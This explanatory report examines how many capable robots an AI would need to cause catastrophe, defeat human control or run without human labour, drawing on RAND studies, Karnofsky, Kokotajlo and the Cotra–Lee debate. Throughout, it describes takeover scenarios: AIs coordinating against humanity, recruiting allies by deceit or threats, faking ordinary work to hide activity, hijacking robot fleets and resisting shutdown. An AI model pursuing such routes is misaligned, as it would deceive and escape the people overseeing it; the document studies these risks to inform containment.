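# How much autonomous machinery would make AI dangerous, and what robotics changes between people and software

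## The question and the three thresholds it contains

Software can act on the physical world in two ways. It can lead a person to do something, as when a program issues a work order and a technician carries it out, or it can send a signal to a machine that moves, heats, cuts or switches something. Both have so far depended on people, who do most of the physical work that keeps computers running, and who fuel, repair and can unplug the machines that computers control. Anyone who studies how people might lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) therefore has to ask how many machines software would need, and how good they would have to be, before it stopped depending on people to act in the world.

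Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, describe robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be an AI system. They worry most about machines that move freely, handle objects with skill and carry enough computing power to run a highly capable AI model on board. Their subject is American national security, so they focus mostly on hostile states and criminals who use AI to take over other people's robots, though they allow for an AI that acts on its own. The distinction matters less for estimating how many machines would be dangerous, because a hijacked lorry does the same damage whether people or an AI hijacked it.

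### What a robot is

A robot has sensors that measure its surroundings and its own position, a controller that turns those measurements into commands, actuators that carry out the commands, and usually a store of energy such as a battery or a fuel tank. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization's standard and the usual reference for definitions, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with actuators and some autonomy that can travel, handle things or position them. Autonomy here means doing the intended task without human intervention, based on the current state and what the robot senses.

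*Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how the parts work in a loop. Sensors take readings, the controller estimates where things are and what a possible action would do to them, the actuators move, and the sensors measure the result. This loop is hard to carry out. An AI model may explain clearly how to pick up a glass and still fail to estimate its weight, detect that it has begun to slip, and tighten the grip in time.

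ISO uses "robot actuator" only for the mechanisms that move a robot. A wider definition suits the question better, in which an actuator is any device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor in a robot's wrist, an excavator or a circuit breaker. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a robot safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, define "physical AI" in a similar way, requiring at least one actuator, a degree of autonomy and no human go-between. *Physical AI* gives the examples of a traffic system that reads detectors across a city and changes the signal timings, and a learned controller that shaped hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting its magnets. A count of robots would miss both, because neither has a body that anyone would call a robot.

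Fixed automation repeats motions that engineers have planned, in a place they have arranged for it. On a car line, for example, a welding arm works behind a fence that keeps people out, and the parts arrive in the same position every time. A free-roaming machine, such as a driverless taxi, moves through places that nobody built or fenced for it and chooses its own route or actions. The two differ only in degree, since ordinary automation also uses feedback. According to *Physical AI*, systems vary in how well they keep working when conditions differ from what their designers expected. An arm that grasps again after a part has shifted is near the fixed end of this range, and a machine that can work out an unfamiliar task from a spoken instruction is near the other end.

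A robot can roam widely without being versatile. A driverless taxi, for example, can cross a whole city but can only drive. Robot foundation models might combine roaming with versatility. These are large models trained on images, text and robot movements that can control robots on many tasks. Zitkovich and colleagues described an early example, RT-2, in 2023. It was trained on pictures and language as well as recorded robot demonstrations, and in their experiments this combination helped it generalise.

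A machine can carry the computer that decides its actions (onboard control), or a person or program can control it from a distance (teleoperation). ISO classes a remotely operated arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot because it lacks the autonomy. That distinction is sensible in a factory standard but misleading when assessing the danger from AI, because a program can control an excavator through a remote link even if the excavator has no intelligence of its own. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* points out that people can already run factories, drive cars and perform surgery remotely. A sufficiently general AI with the same controls could do so too.

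A teleoperated machine also stops being useful if someone jams or cuts its link, while a machine under onboard control can carry on. Most advanced machines will probably mix remote and onboard control, because some decisions have to be made faster than others. *Physical AI* describes allocating tasks over minutes or hours, choosing movements over seconds and issuing motor commands over milliseconds. A distant AI could therefore set a robot's goals over an ordinary network, but a computer on or near the robot has to keep it upright. Vermeer and colleagues infer that a robot without the hardware to run a large model is probably less useful to an attacker who relies on one.

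### Damage, force and self-sufficiency

"Dangerous" can mean several things, which require different numbers and kinds of machines. The literature has no settled names for these thresholds, so this report uses damage threshold, force threshold and self-sufficiency threshold.

An AI reaches the *damage threshold* when it controls enough machines to cause a catastrophe before people can stop them. It may not need many, because much of the destructive energy can come from the target. Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work within range of the blast, fire and chemicals, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's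 container shipping capacity. Vermeer and colleagues did not simulate this scenario or estimate how many machines it would take. The number would depend on how much fuel people keep in one place and how quickly the emergency services arrive. The vehicles used in such an attack would not be able to run a chip factory.

The *force threshold* is the point at which an AI has enough machines to defeat human attempts to regain control. The port attackers could succeed completely and still be far below it. Once they had used up their explosives, soldiers could surround them and people could refuse to refuel them. The threshold depends on how much force people can bring against the AI, so it can fall without anyone building a robot for an AI's benefit. Alt and colleagues similarly argue that when an army automates, the number of people who must agree to a coup drops from thousands to a few at the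 top. Such an army also has few soldiers who could refuse an order that ultimately came from a machine.

At the *self-sufficiency threshold*, there are enough machines to maintain and expand an AI's power supply, chips and robots with no human labour. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a similar threshold: a population of AIs that could go on copying itself if every human died. This requires far more than force. A fleet of armed drones could beat every police force in a country and then stop working because no machine can replace a failed transformer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra estimates that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies. Lee adds that it would also need the know-how of thousands of people in Taiwan's chip factories,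 who know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Much of that knowledge is in no textbook. Even a "lights-out" factory, one with no standing staff on the floor, still needs people; *Physical AI* notes that their work moves to supervision, maintenance and handling exceptions.

The thresholds need not be crossed in a fixed order. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while people still did key physical jobs for them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule without robots by enslaving people, but would need its own robotic infrastructure to rule a world without people. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would not have to build its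 first machines, because it could take control of industrial machines that people have already made and use those to build the next ones. Self-sufficiency could also come before takeover, since a group of mines and factories could run entirely without human labour and still have no defence against bombing.

A *seed* is the smallest set of machines that could build all the others it needs, given raw materials and energy. It could be small and harmless at first, but it matters because of what it becomes if people leave it alone. *Closure* is the share of its own parts that a self-reproducing set of machines can make. A set with 95 per cent closure still stops growing when deliveries of the remaining 5 per cent stop, so if those parts are chips, whoever makes the chips can halt its growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers for a time before fully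 autonomous robot factories exist. During that period, people would supply what the machines could not yet make themselves.

The *doubling time* is how long a stock of machines, or their yearly output, takes to double. The two can grow at different rates. If factories make 1,000 robots this year, 2,000 next year and 4,000 the year after, output doubles every year, but the stock grows faster, from 1,000 to 3,000 to 7,000, if no robots wear out. With wear, the stock may grow more slowly or not at all.

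### Why a count of robots misleads

In a bare count of machines, a vacuum cleaner counts as much as a mining truck. Caterpillar's 797F, one of the larger trucks, has a gross power of 2,983 kilowatts (4,000 horsepower) and weighs 623,690 kilograms loaded, including 363 tonnes of payload, according to the maker's *797F Mining Truck*. A dealer's page, Barloworld Equipment's *797F Mining Truck*, lists it as factory-ready for Caterpillar's autonomous hauling system. Komatsu's 930E, which also runs without drivers, weighs about 502 tonnes in total and has an engine of 2,700 or 3,500 horsepower, according to Coal Age's *Komatsu Commemorates the 930th Production of Its Model 930E Haul Truck*.

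A robot vacuum, by contrast, runs on a small battery, and its owner can pick it up. A humanoid falls somewhere between the vacuum and the 797F. If it weighs as much as a 75-kilogram adult and walks at 1.5 metres per second, its energy of motion (half the mass times the square of the speed) is about 84 joules. A loaded 797F moving at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) has about 31 million joules, some 370,000 times as much, and weighs more than 8,000 times as much as the humanoid. The speeds and the humanoid's weight are assumptions, but no reasonable change to them would make the two machines comparable.

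On mass and power alone, then, humanoids would hardly matter, but dexterity moves them up the ranking. Vermeer and colleagues observe that a hacked Roomba could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, because a general-purpose body can do a wider range of things. A humanoid with good enough hands could open a valve or replace a fuse, which a truck cannot do, and it could also load the truck. Whether present hands are good enough is disputed. Lee doubts it because robots now on the market lack the touch sensors and fine control of force that a human hand has.

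How long a machine runs matters as much as what it can do. Lee contrasts the human body, which works for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. These limits matter little in a single attack, which may be over within an hour, but they are crippling for holding territory. A million humanoids that each broke down after a week could be a formidable army at first, but most would be useless a week later unless they were repaired. To be self-sufficient, they would need machines to do the repairs.

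A global total of machines does not show their reach, meaning where they can act. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, Lee says, someone has to be at that mine to do the part of the job that automation cannot. Surplus robots in Shenzhen warehouses do not help. Reach also limits the 797F haul truck, which is enormously powerful but mostly confined to mines, where it could hit little besides the mine itself.

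Software can also change the value of every machine in the count at once. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's humanoids are of little use because they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". Cotra leans towards brains. If she is right, better models would make today's nearly useless robots capable, and the effective count could jump as soon as the update is installed. If Lee is right that the hands and motors are the problem, existing robots will stay nearly irrelevant to self-sufficiency, and only later designs will count towards it.

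The number of separate break-ins a hijacker needs also depends on how much software the robots share. Ten thousand robots that take updates from one maker may all have the same flaw, while ten thousand with a hundred unrelated controllers may require a hundred attacks. Vermeer and colleagues therefore describe capable robots as "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker. Among other measures, they suggest that robots accept updates only by cable at authorised charging stations, and that makers limit speed, range of motion and torque where the job allows. A census would count a robot with such limits the same as any other, even though it is much less dangerous.

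Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet in the field may require physical visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how fast people can respond. A permanent network connection would let the owner stop every robot at once, but it would also give an intruder a way in. So two fleets of the same size and model may differ greatly in how hard they are to steal or stop.

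This raises three practical questions. How many capable, mobile and powerful machines would have to exist before an AI could use them beyond human control? How does progress in robotics weaken the hold people have over software? And what technology does a society need for *containment*? Containment means keeping an AI's effects within limits that people set, by detecting it, isolating it or switching it off, and by being able to do without it. The evidence consists of arguments, models of industrial growth, experiments with AI in robot bodies, counts of real machines, records of incidents, and forecasts. There is no agreed figure for any of the thresholds, and a number from one kind of evidence seldom transfers to another. For example, a count of trucks doesn't show whether an AI could drive them, and even an experiment in which an AI drives one doesn't show how many it could get.

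## Arguments about how much harm software could do with few or no robots

An AI with no robots could still get people to act for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them, and it could take over machinery that people already run. Several writers think these methods would be enough to reach the damage threshold, and perhaps the force threshold. In *Domination*, Matthew Butterick calls the belief that a hostile AI would build an army of humanoids the "Skynet fallacy", after the AI in the *Terminator* films. He finds the belief economically irrational because simpler and cheaper methods of attack exist.

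The arguments concern future systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios says AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Of these, only gaining access to real-world systems has much to do with machinery. Axios also notes that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble what people fear.

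### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out a detailed version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they would want to, and assumes that people keep building AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He assumes these AIs can do roughly what a person working remotely at a computer can do, without requiring abilities far beyond human ones.

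He begins by estimating how many there would be. Training a large AI model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains one already has the computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power such a system might need. For one that arrives around 2036, he assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train it and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run it. The computers that trained it could then run it for

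10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 317 million years. Spread over one year, that makes some 300 million copies, or about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. It is also more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, reserves included.

The result depends on the ratio of two very uncertain numbers. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate and changing nothing else would cut the population to about 30 million. He notes that using all of her central assumptions would give more copies than his own do, but at a later date. According to the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. Karnofsky's population figure is 1,500 times as large. Yudkowsky and Soares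 put little weight on such counts because they doubt that one instance of an AI will ever be much like one person.

The copies could then earn money, use it to buy or rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks this could lead to billions of AIs and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one, though he admits it is hard to say how quickly.

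People could still unplug the servers, so the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need what he calls a headquarters, a property where they can run computers and build things without interference. Human allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, and the authorities would see only a human business. The AIs might win these allies with money, lies, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. AIs inside a company might instead produce convincing evidence of ordinary work while using its servers for something else. If armies had already put AIs in charge of drones and other equipment, defending territory might be fairly easy. The AIs could also deter an attack, as many small countries do, especially while the purpose of the headquarters remained unclear.

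He thinks restricting the number of copies would not remove the problem. He describes a world with many computers but few AIs running on them as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman. One AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself could recruit a few people, and through them earn money and rent more machines.

Karnofsky describes several ways the AIs could win from there. They could build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, infiltrate computers so thoroughly that they could disable everyone else's equipment, or develop extremely powerful weapons such as bioweapons. The AIs in his argument start with no robots, and only the military build-up would need a large stock of machines.

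The weakest part of Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that the AIs work together. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. That is alarming if they are all on the same side, but if a few million of them preferred to warn us, their numbers would help us too. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if the AIs were willing to coordinate against them, which is true but repeats the assumption. Copies of one model share their training, so the assumption is more plausible for them than for models from different companies.

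### Borrowed infrastructure

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it developed something better. It could use existing computers as well as industrial machines, and it could get started in biotechnology by using laboratories that make DNA to order. They also expect that soon after there is an AI that could take over if it had a million instances, there will be one that has a million, because copying takes minutes.

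They compare this with human history. People started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, and a superintelligence would start with that civilisation's industry already in place. The comparison leaves out that the first people had bodies, so they could find food, make tools and raise children from the beginning. An AI that uses a power station depends on the crew who run it. This matters very little as long as the crew suspect nothing, but in an open conflict they may stop coming to work, and then the AI has to force them, replace them or do without the power.

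People already follow many instructions from software without asking where they come from. A reader of Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, gave the example of Amazon warehouse staff, who take items off shelves and pack them as the system directs. An AI that controlled the system could send the goods anywhere. The same reader suggested that an AI in control of a map service could send large numbers of drivers down the wrong roads. Someone who replied welcomed the examples but could not see how traffic jams and consumer drones would lead to taking over the world. Both seem right. An AI that controlled routine instructions could do serious damage, but people would change the routine once they understood what was happening.

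### Lee's case from physical force

Before his debate with Cotra about self-sufficiency, Lee argued in Understanding AI against the idea that superior intelligence leads to world domination. He wrote that controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* disputes the same idea but focuses on persuasion. It describes a villain too frail to do anything physical without a mechanical aid or an accomplice, and argues that people who predict an AI apocalypse overrate raw intelligence.

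In the discussion of his article, Lee responded to Karnofsky's claim that AIs could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He supposed the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do with them. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. Workers with the right skills would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, which might take years, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but a global war would also need heavy equipment that only larger sites can produce.

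Raising the AI's workforce from Lee's million to Karnofsky's 300 million would not help much with any of this, since remote workers cannot make concrete set faster. They might think of better cover stories, and Lee concedes that a superintelligent AI could think of something he can't.

The risk that recruits will expose a secret project depends heavily on how much they know. Suppose each recruit has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the project. With 100 recruits, the chance that at least one reports it is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. If the recruits know so little that the chance is 0.01 per cent each, 1,000 of them give only a 10 per cent risk of exposure. These percentages are invented, but they show why the quiet purchases of land and servers that Karnofsky describes are more believable than a secret tank factory. Each robot that replaces a recruit also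 removes someone who might have reported the project or refused to help.

War also requires a steady supply of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and longer supply lines are easier to cut. If an AI could invent a technology that made supply trivial, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves, it could strike almost at once. Otherwise it would have to gather chips and robots over months or years, which would give people time to find it, restrict it or bargain with it. People's estimates of how likely an AI takeover is may depend heavily on whether they expect such a technology. Logistics matter much less for the damage threshold, because an attack that ends within hours needs few supplies.

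Lee counts on people noticing the AI and stopping it. Exercises at RAND suggest that stopping it could be harder than he allows. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. In the scenario, AI also controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems.

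The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised machines, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to make one. The exercise shows that a government can notice an attack and still not know whom to fight. It doesn't show that an AI could get so far, because the designers wrote its spread into the scenario. The AI in the exercise needed no factory or permit and avoided most of Lee's obstacles, because it took over machines that other people had already bought and installed.

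Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He would rather keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure than try to prevent anyone from creating a hostile one. He acknowledges that his confidence depends on a restraint that people may not keep up.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three historical cases of small forces beating much larger ones to argue that a small AI could take over the world without an overwhelming advantage. He warns that he is not a historian and that historical cases prove nothing about AI.

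Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost the capital to an uprising, and returned for the final assault in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting, and ruled through him and later through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand men, aimed only to capture and hold the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, and had done so by 1513.

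The obvious objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox killed many people on all sides during Cortés's war, and Pizarro arrived when the Incas were suffering both a plague and a civil war. After readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Afonso is his best evidence, because neither plague nor civil war helped him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did. But Afonso attempted less than Cortés and Pizarro and had more support from home.

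Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the conquests. He says that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, partly because of experience, and that an AI's intelligence might give it a similar advantage. In the AI takeover he describes, a human faction with AI advisers defeats the factions without them, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

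Some of this carries over well to software. In the last battle for the Aztec capital, Cortés had between 80 and 200 allies for every Spaniard, so most of the force on his side belonged to other people. An AI could also exploit existing quarrels. It could pretend to speak for a powerful state, which Kokotajlo thinks may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get their first audiences.

Software would lack the Spaniards' bodies and weapons, which let them seize an emperor, guard him and fight their way out of a city at night. A commenter on Lee's article made a related point about North America, where Europeans arrived with guns that would have taken them decades to make from scratch. An AI might also lose its electricity if its allies changed their minds, a weakness Cortés did not have. The conquests also took longer than the famous battles suggest. Spain did not complete its control of the Inca lands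 until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. The precedent therefore supports the claim that a few clever outsiders can direct a great many local people, but gives little reason to think that they could do it without being physically present.

### Hijacked robots

By hijacking robots, an AI would gain that physical presence without having to build anything. Vermeer and colleagues, whose imagined attack on the Los Angeles ports illustrates the damage threshold, worry that millions of robots could be vulnerable because they share the same flaws. Hijacked robots would have enough intelligence of their own to carry out malicious instructions without the attacker steering each one.

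They divide the possible effects by who is responsible and how bad the result is:

| Who is responsible | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threats against leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threats against opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
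| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

Vermeer and colleagues' table has no row for an AI acting alone, although they say elsewhere that a misaligned or rogue AI could coordinate attacks on the largest scale. They leave out wars in which a state uses robots it built for that purpose. Their subject is machines that their owners trust, which they compare to insider threats, meaning employees who turn against their organisation.

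Their evidence for the size of the threat is a set of market projections for mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. Together, the projected machines far outnumber American federal employees and military personnel, and therefore also the officials responsible for overseeing them. But the total includes products from many makers, so "millions" is an upper limit on how many machines a hijacker might take, and any one flaw could expose only thousands.

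Vermeer and colleagues also argue that if robots had taken over much of the repair work on roads, pipelines and power lines, few trained people might be left to do it after an attack, when nobody would trust the robots. The damage from a given attack could therefore grow as a society automates, even if the attacker used no more machines than before.

### What extinction would require

Another RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considered human extinction, which is far harder to cause than a destroyed port or a lost war. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war,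 pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try.

RAND concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too spread out for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. A pandemic was a plausible route to extinction, but a very difficult one. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases might not, if an AI could get industry to produce them without anyone intervening. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND also considered combinations of these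 methods, which would raise the probability of extinction.

In every case the AI would need four capabilities. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going once there were no people to support it. Vermeer's team judged that an AI without all four would fail. Persuading people and controlling existing systems might take no robots. Keeping going would be harder without them, because the AI would have to complete the extinction while power stations and data centres were losing their staff.

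### Which arguments imply a minimum number of robots

None of these writers gives a minimum number of machines. Karnofsky's argument implies no minimum for the damage threshold, because paid or deceived people can do the physical work. The argument from borrowed infrastructure implies none either, as long as the people who run the infrastructure keep working. The RAND port attack does imply a minimum, which is larger than the number of machines that take part. For illustration, if an attack needed 1,000 vehicles in one region, and a flaw gave access to 2 per cent of the vehicles there, the region would have to contain 50,000, so the total number of machines matters even to an attacker who needs few of them.

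The number of robots an AI would need to reach the force threshold depends on its human allies. The faction with AI advisers that Kokotajlo describes needs none, since people do the fighting. Lee's objections imply a large number, because the AI would need machines for every essential job whose workers might report the AI or refuse to work for it. An AI that could disable its opponents' equipment would need fewer robots, though it would still need people or machines to hold what it had won.

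Human extinction is the only outcome that would leave AIs with no people to do physical work. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay named after the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, argues that killing people would be easier than automating the economy first. But AIs that wanted to replace humanity would have little use for an economy that still relied on human manual work. On that view, they would need at least enough machines to do all of that work.

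## Arguments about when AI would stop needing human hands

People have leverage over software because they do most of the physical work that keeps it running, and they can stop. How quickly a walkout would disrupt the software depends on which jobs stop.

The crews who run power stations and repair the grid could stop an AI fastest, because chips stop the moment they lose electricity. Batteries and backup generators would keep the chips running for hours or days, until someone had to deliver fuel. If the technicians who replace failed servers, pumps and transformers stopped work, the effect would be slower, since a data centre loses capacity gradually as parts fail. If the workers in chip factories walked out, existing chips would run for years, but the AI could neither replace them nor add to them. A miners' strike would take even longer to affect the AI, because stocks of refined metal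 and silicon would last a while.

The faster methods also hurt people more. A power cut that shuts down a data centre may also shut down a hospital, and miners seldom know whether the copper they mine will go into servers or household appliances.

Soldiers and police would be the ones to retake a data centre by force, and a government needs their obedience to use force on its own citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. The paper extends this point to society as a whole. Economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because nothing works without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human labour and thought.

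### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes what AIs would have to do to reach the self-sufficiency threshold, where they could keep copying themselves even if every human died. To stay switched on, they would have to constantly repair power lines, buildings and machines. To grow, they could at first compress their models to fit more copies on the same chips, but they could only compress them so far. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would need new raw materials as the old ones became scarce, and would have to cope with heat and pollution from their factories and with rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

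AI could be capable of all this and still not meet the definition. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if the owners had kept a human crew, the station would have no robots on the day the crew died. Cotra doubts that this gap between capability and adoption would last more than a couple of years within the AI industry, which has a culture of adopting new technology and faces little consumer regulation. Such a short gap is more plausible for chip designers than for mining companies and electricity grids, which the AIs would need just as much.

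She also expects a period when many robots are at work but people still do odd jobs throughout the system, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

In the debate with Lee, she suggests tracking weaker milestones by asking how many people a given population of AIs needs, and whether they must be experts or need only do as the AI tells them. Her example is an AI population kept going by a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras on their heads and take instructions through earpieces. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could coerce that many people, or find that many willing to help it against everyone else.

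### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. They differ mostly because they disagree about manual dexterity, repairs, know-how and how many sites need someone physically present.

Lee attributes current robots' trouble with handling objects to their hardware, while Cotra leans towards blaming their software. Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is "just physics", whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who, as she understands him, argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels and so cannot collect the data to teach a robot to use touch as people do. Others reply that robots could make up for this with different sensors,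 much as driverless cars add radar and laser ranging to their cameras.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives evidence for Cotra's side in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable. A good enough mind can evidently do skilled work with crude hands, although the user of a hook also has the rest of a human body to work with. It is less clear whether such work can be done cheaply, because Binder also says that remote control was worth the cost only where a person could not be present.

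Lee concedes that robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. Binder expects similar changes, such as tools that bolt directly onto a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need fingers to grip them.

Lee worries about repair at least as much as dexterity. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where small robots from the delivery company Starship carried lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but that still hasn't happened. He doesn't know exactly why, but suspects a mix of the engineering needed to make the robots reliable, the cost of maintenance staff, and thin profits.

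Cotra and Lee agree that once a good robot is in production, output and cost may follow a predictable curve, as they have for solar panels. But Lee objects that the curve leaves out repairs. He says a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be economically viable.

Binder's figures suggest that a robot might be worth using even if it needed repairs every week. He supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At that rate, a robot that fails after one week has already saved about $5,000, so weekly repairs would be worthwhile if each cost less than that. The calculation assumes that the robot works as fast and as well as a person, which is part of what Lee doubts.

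Self-sufficiency differs from profitability because the robots have to do the repairs themselves. As a hypothetical example, if a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making the parts, a fifth of the fleet's work goes on repairs. If each repair took 120 hours, the fleet would shrink however large it was at the start. Lee is therefore right to ask about repairs separately from the number of robots.

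He also doubts that firms will want humanoids for most jobs. A simpler machine bolted to the floor can often do 90 per cent of a task more cheaply, as long as a person sets the box of parts beside it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire someone for the rest, which may take a long time to automate. He says Waymo's driverless cars handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99 per cent.

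The argument about unwritten know-how centres on chip factories. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AIs on this know-how because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AIs may become good enough at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

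Lee and Cotra disagree about how profitable it would be to replace the remaining workers in chip factories. Lee assumes that the factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that people remain mainly to fix broken machines, which takes very specific knowledge. If so, replacing them would save their wages but might not make the factory run much faster. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply, and Collier adds that efforts to build factories in America run short of trained staff. Lee accepts that there will be pressure to automate.

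Know-how could be the first source of leverage over AI that people lose. Once a model has learned a technician's job, every copy of the model can know it, even if the technician is still needed for the physical work. Learning by trial and error without the technicians would be riskier, because the AIs would ruin equipment and wafers while the chips they ran on aged.

Lee also argued that an AI could not gather the workers it needed in one town, because jobs such as logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and crawling under buildings to connect it are spread thinly over the world. When Cotra proposed her milestone of a thousand people, he answered that it would take "tens of millions", though he later said he didn't know whether the figure was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He added that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots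 that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

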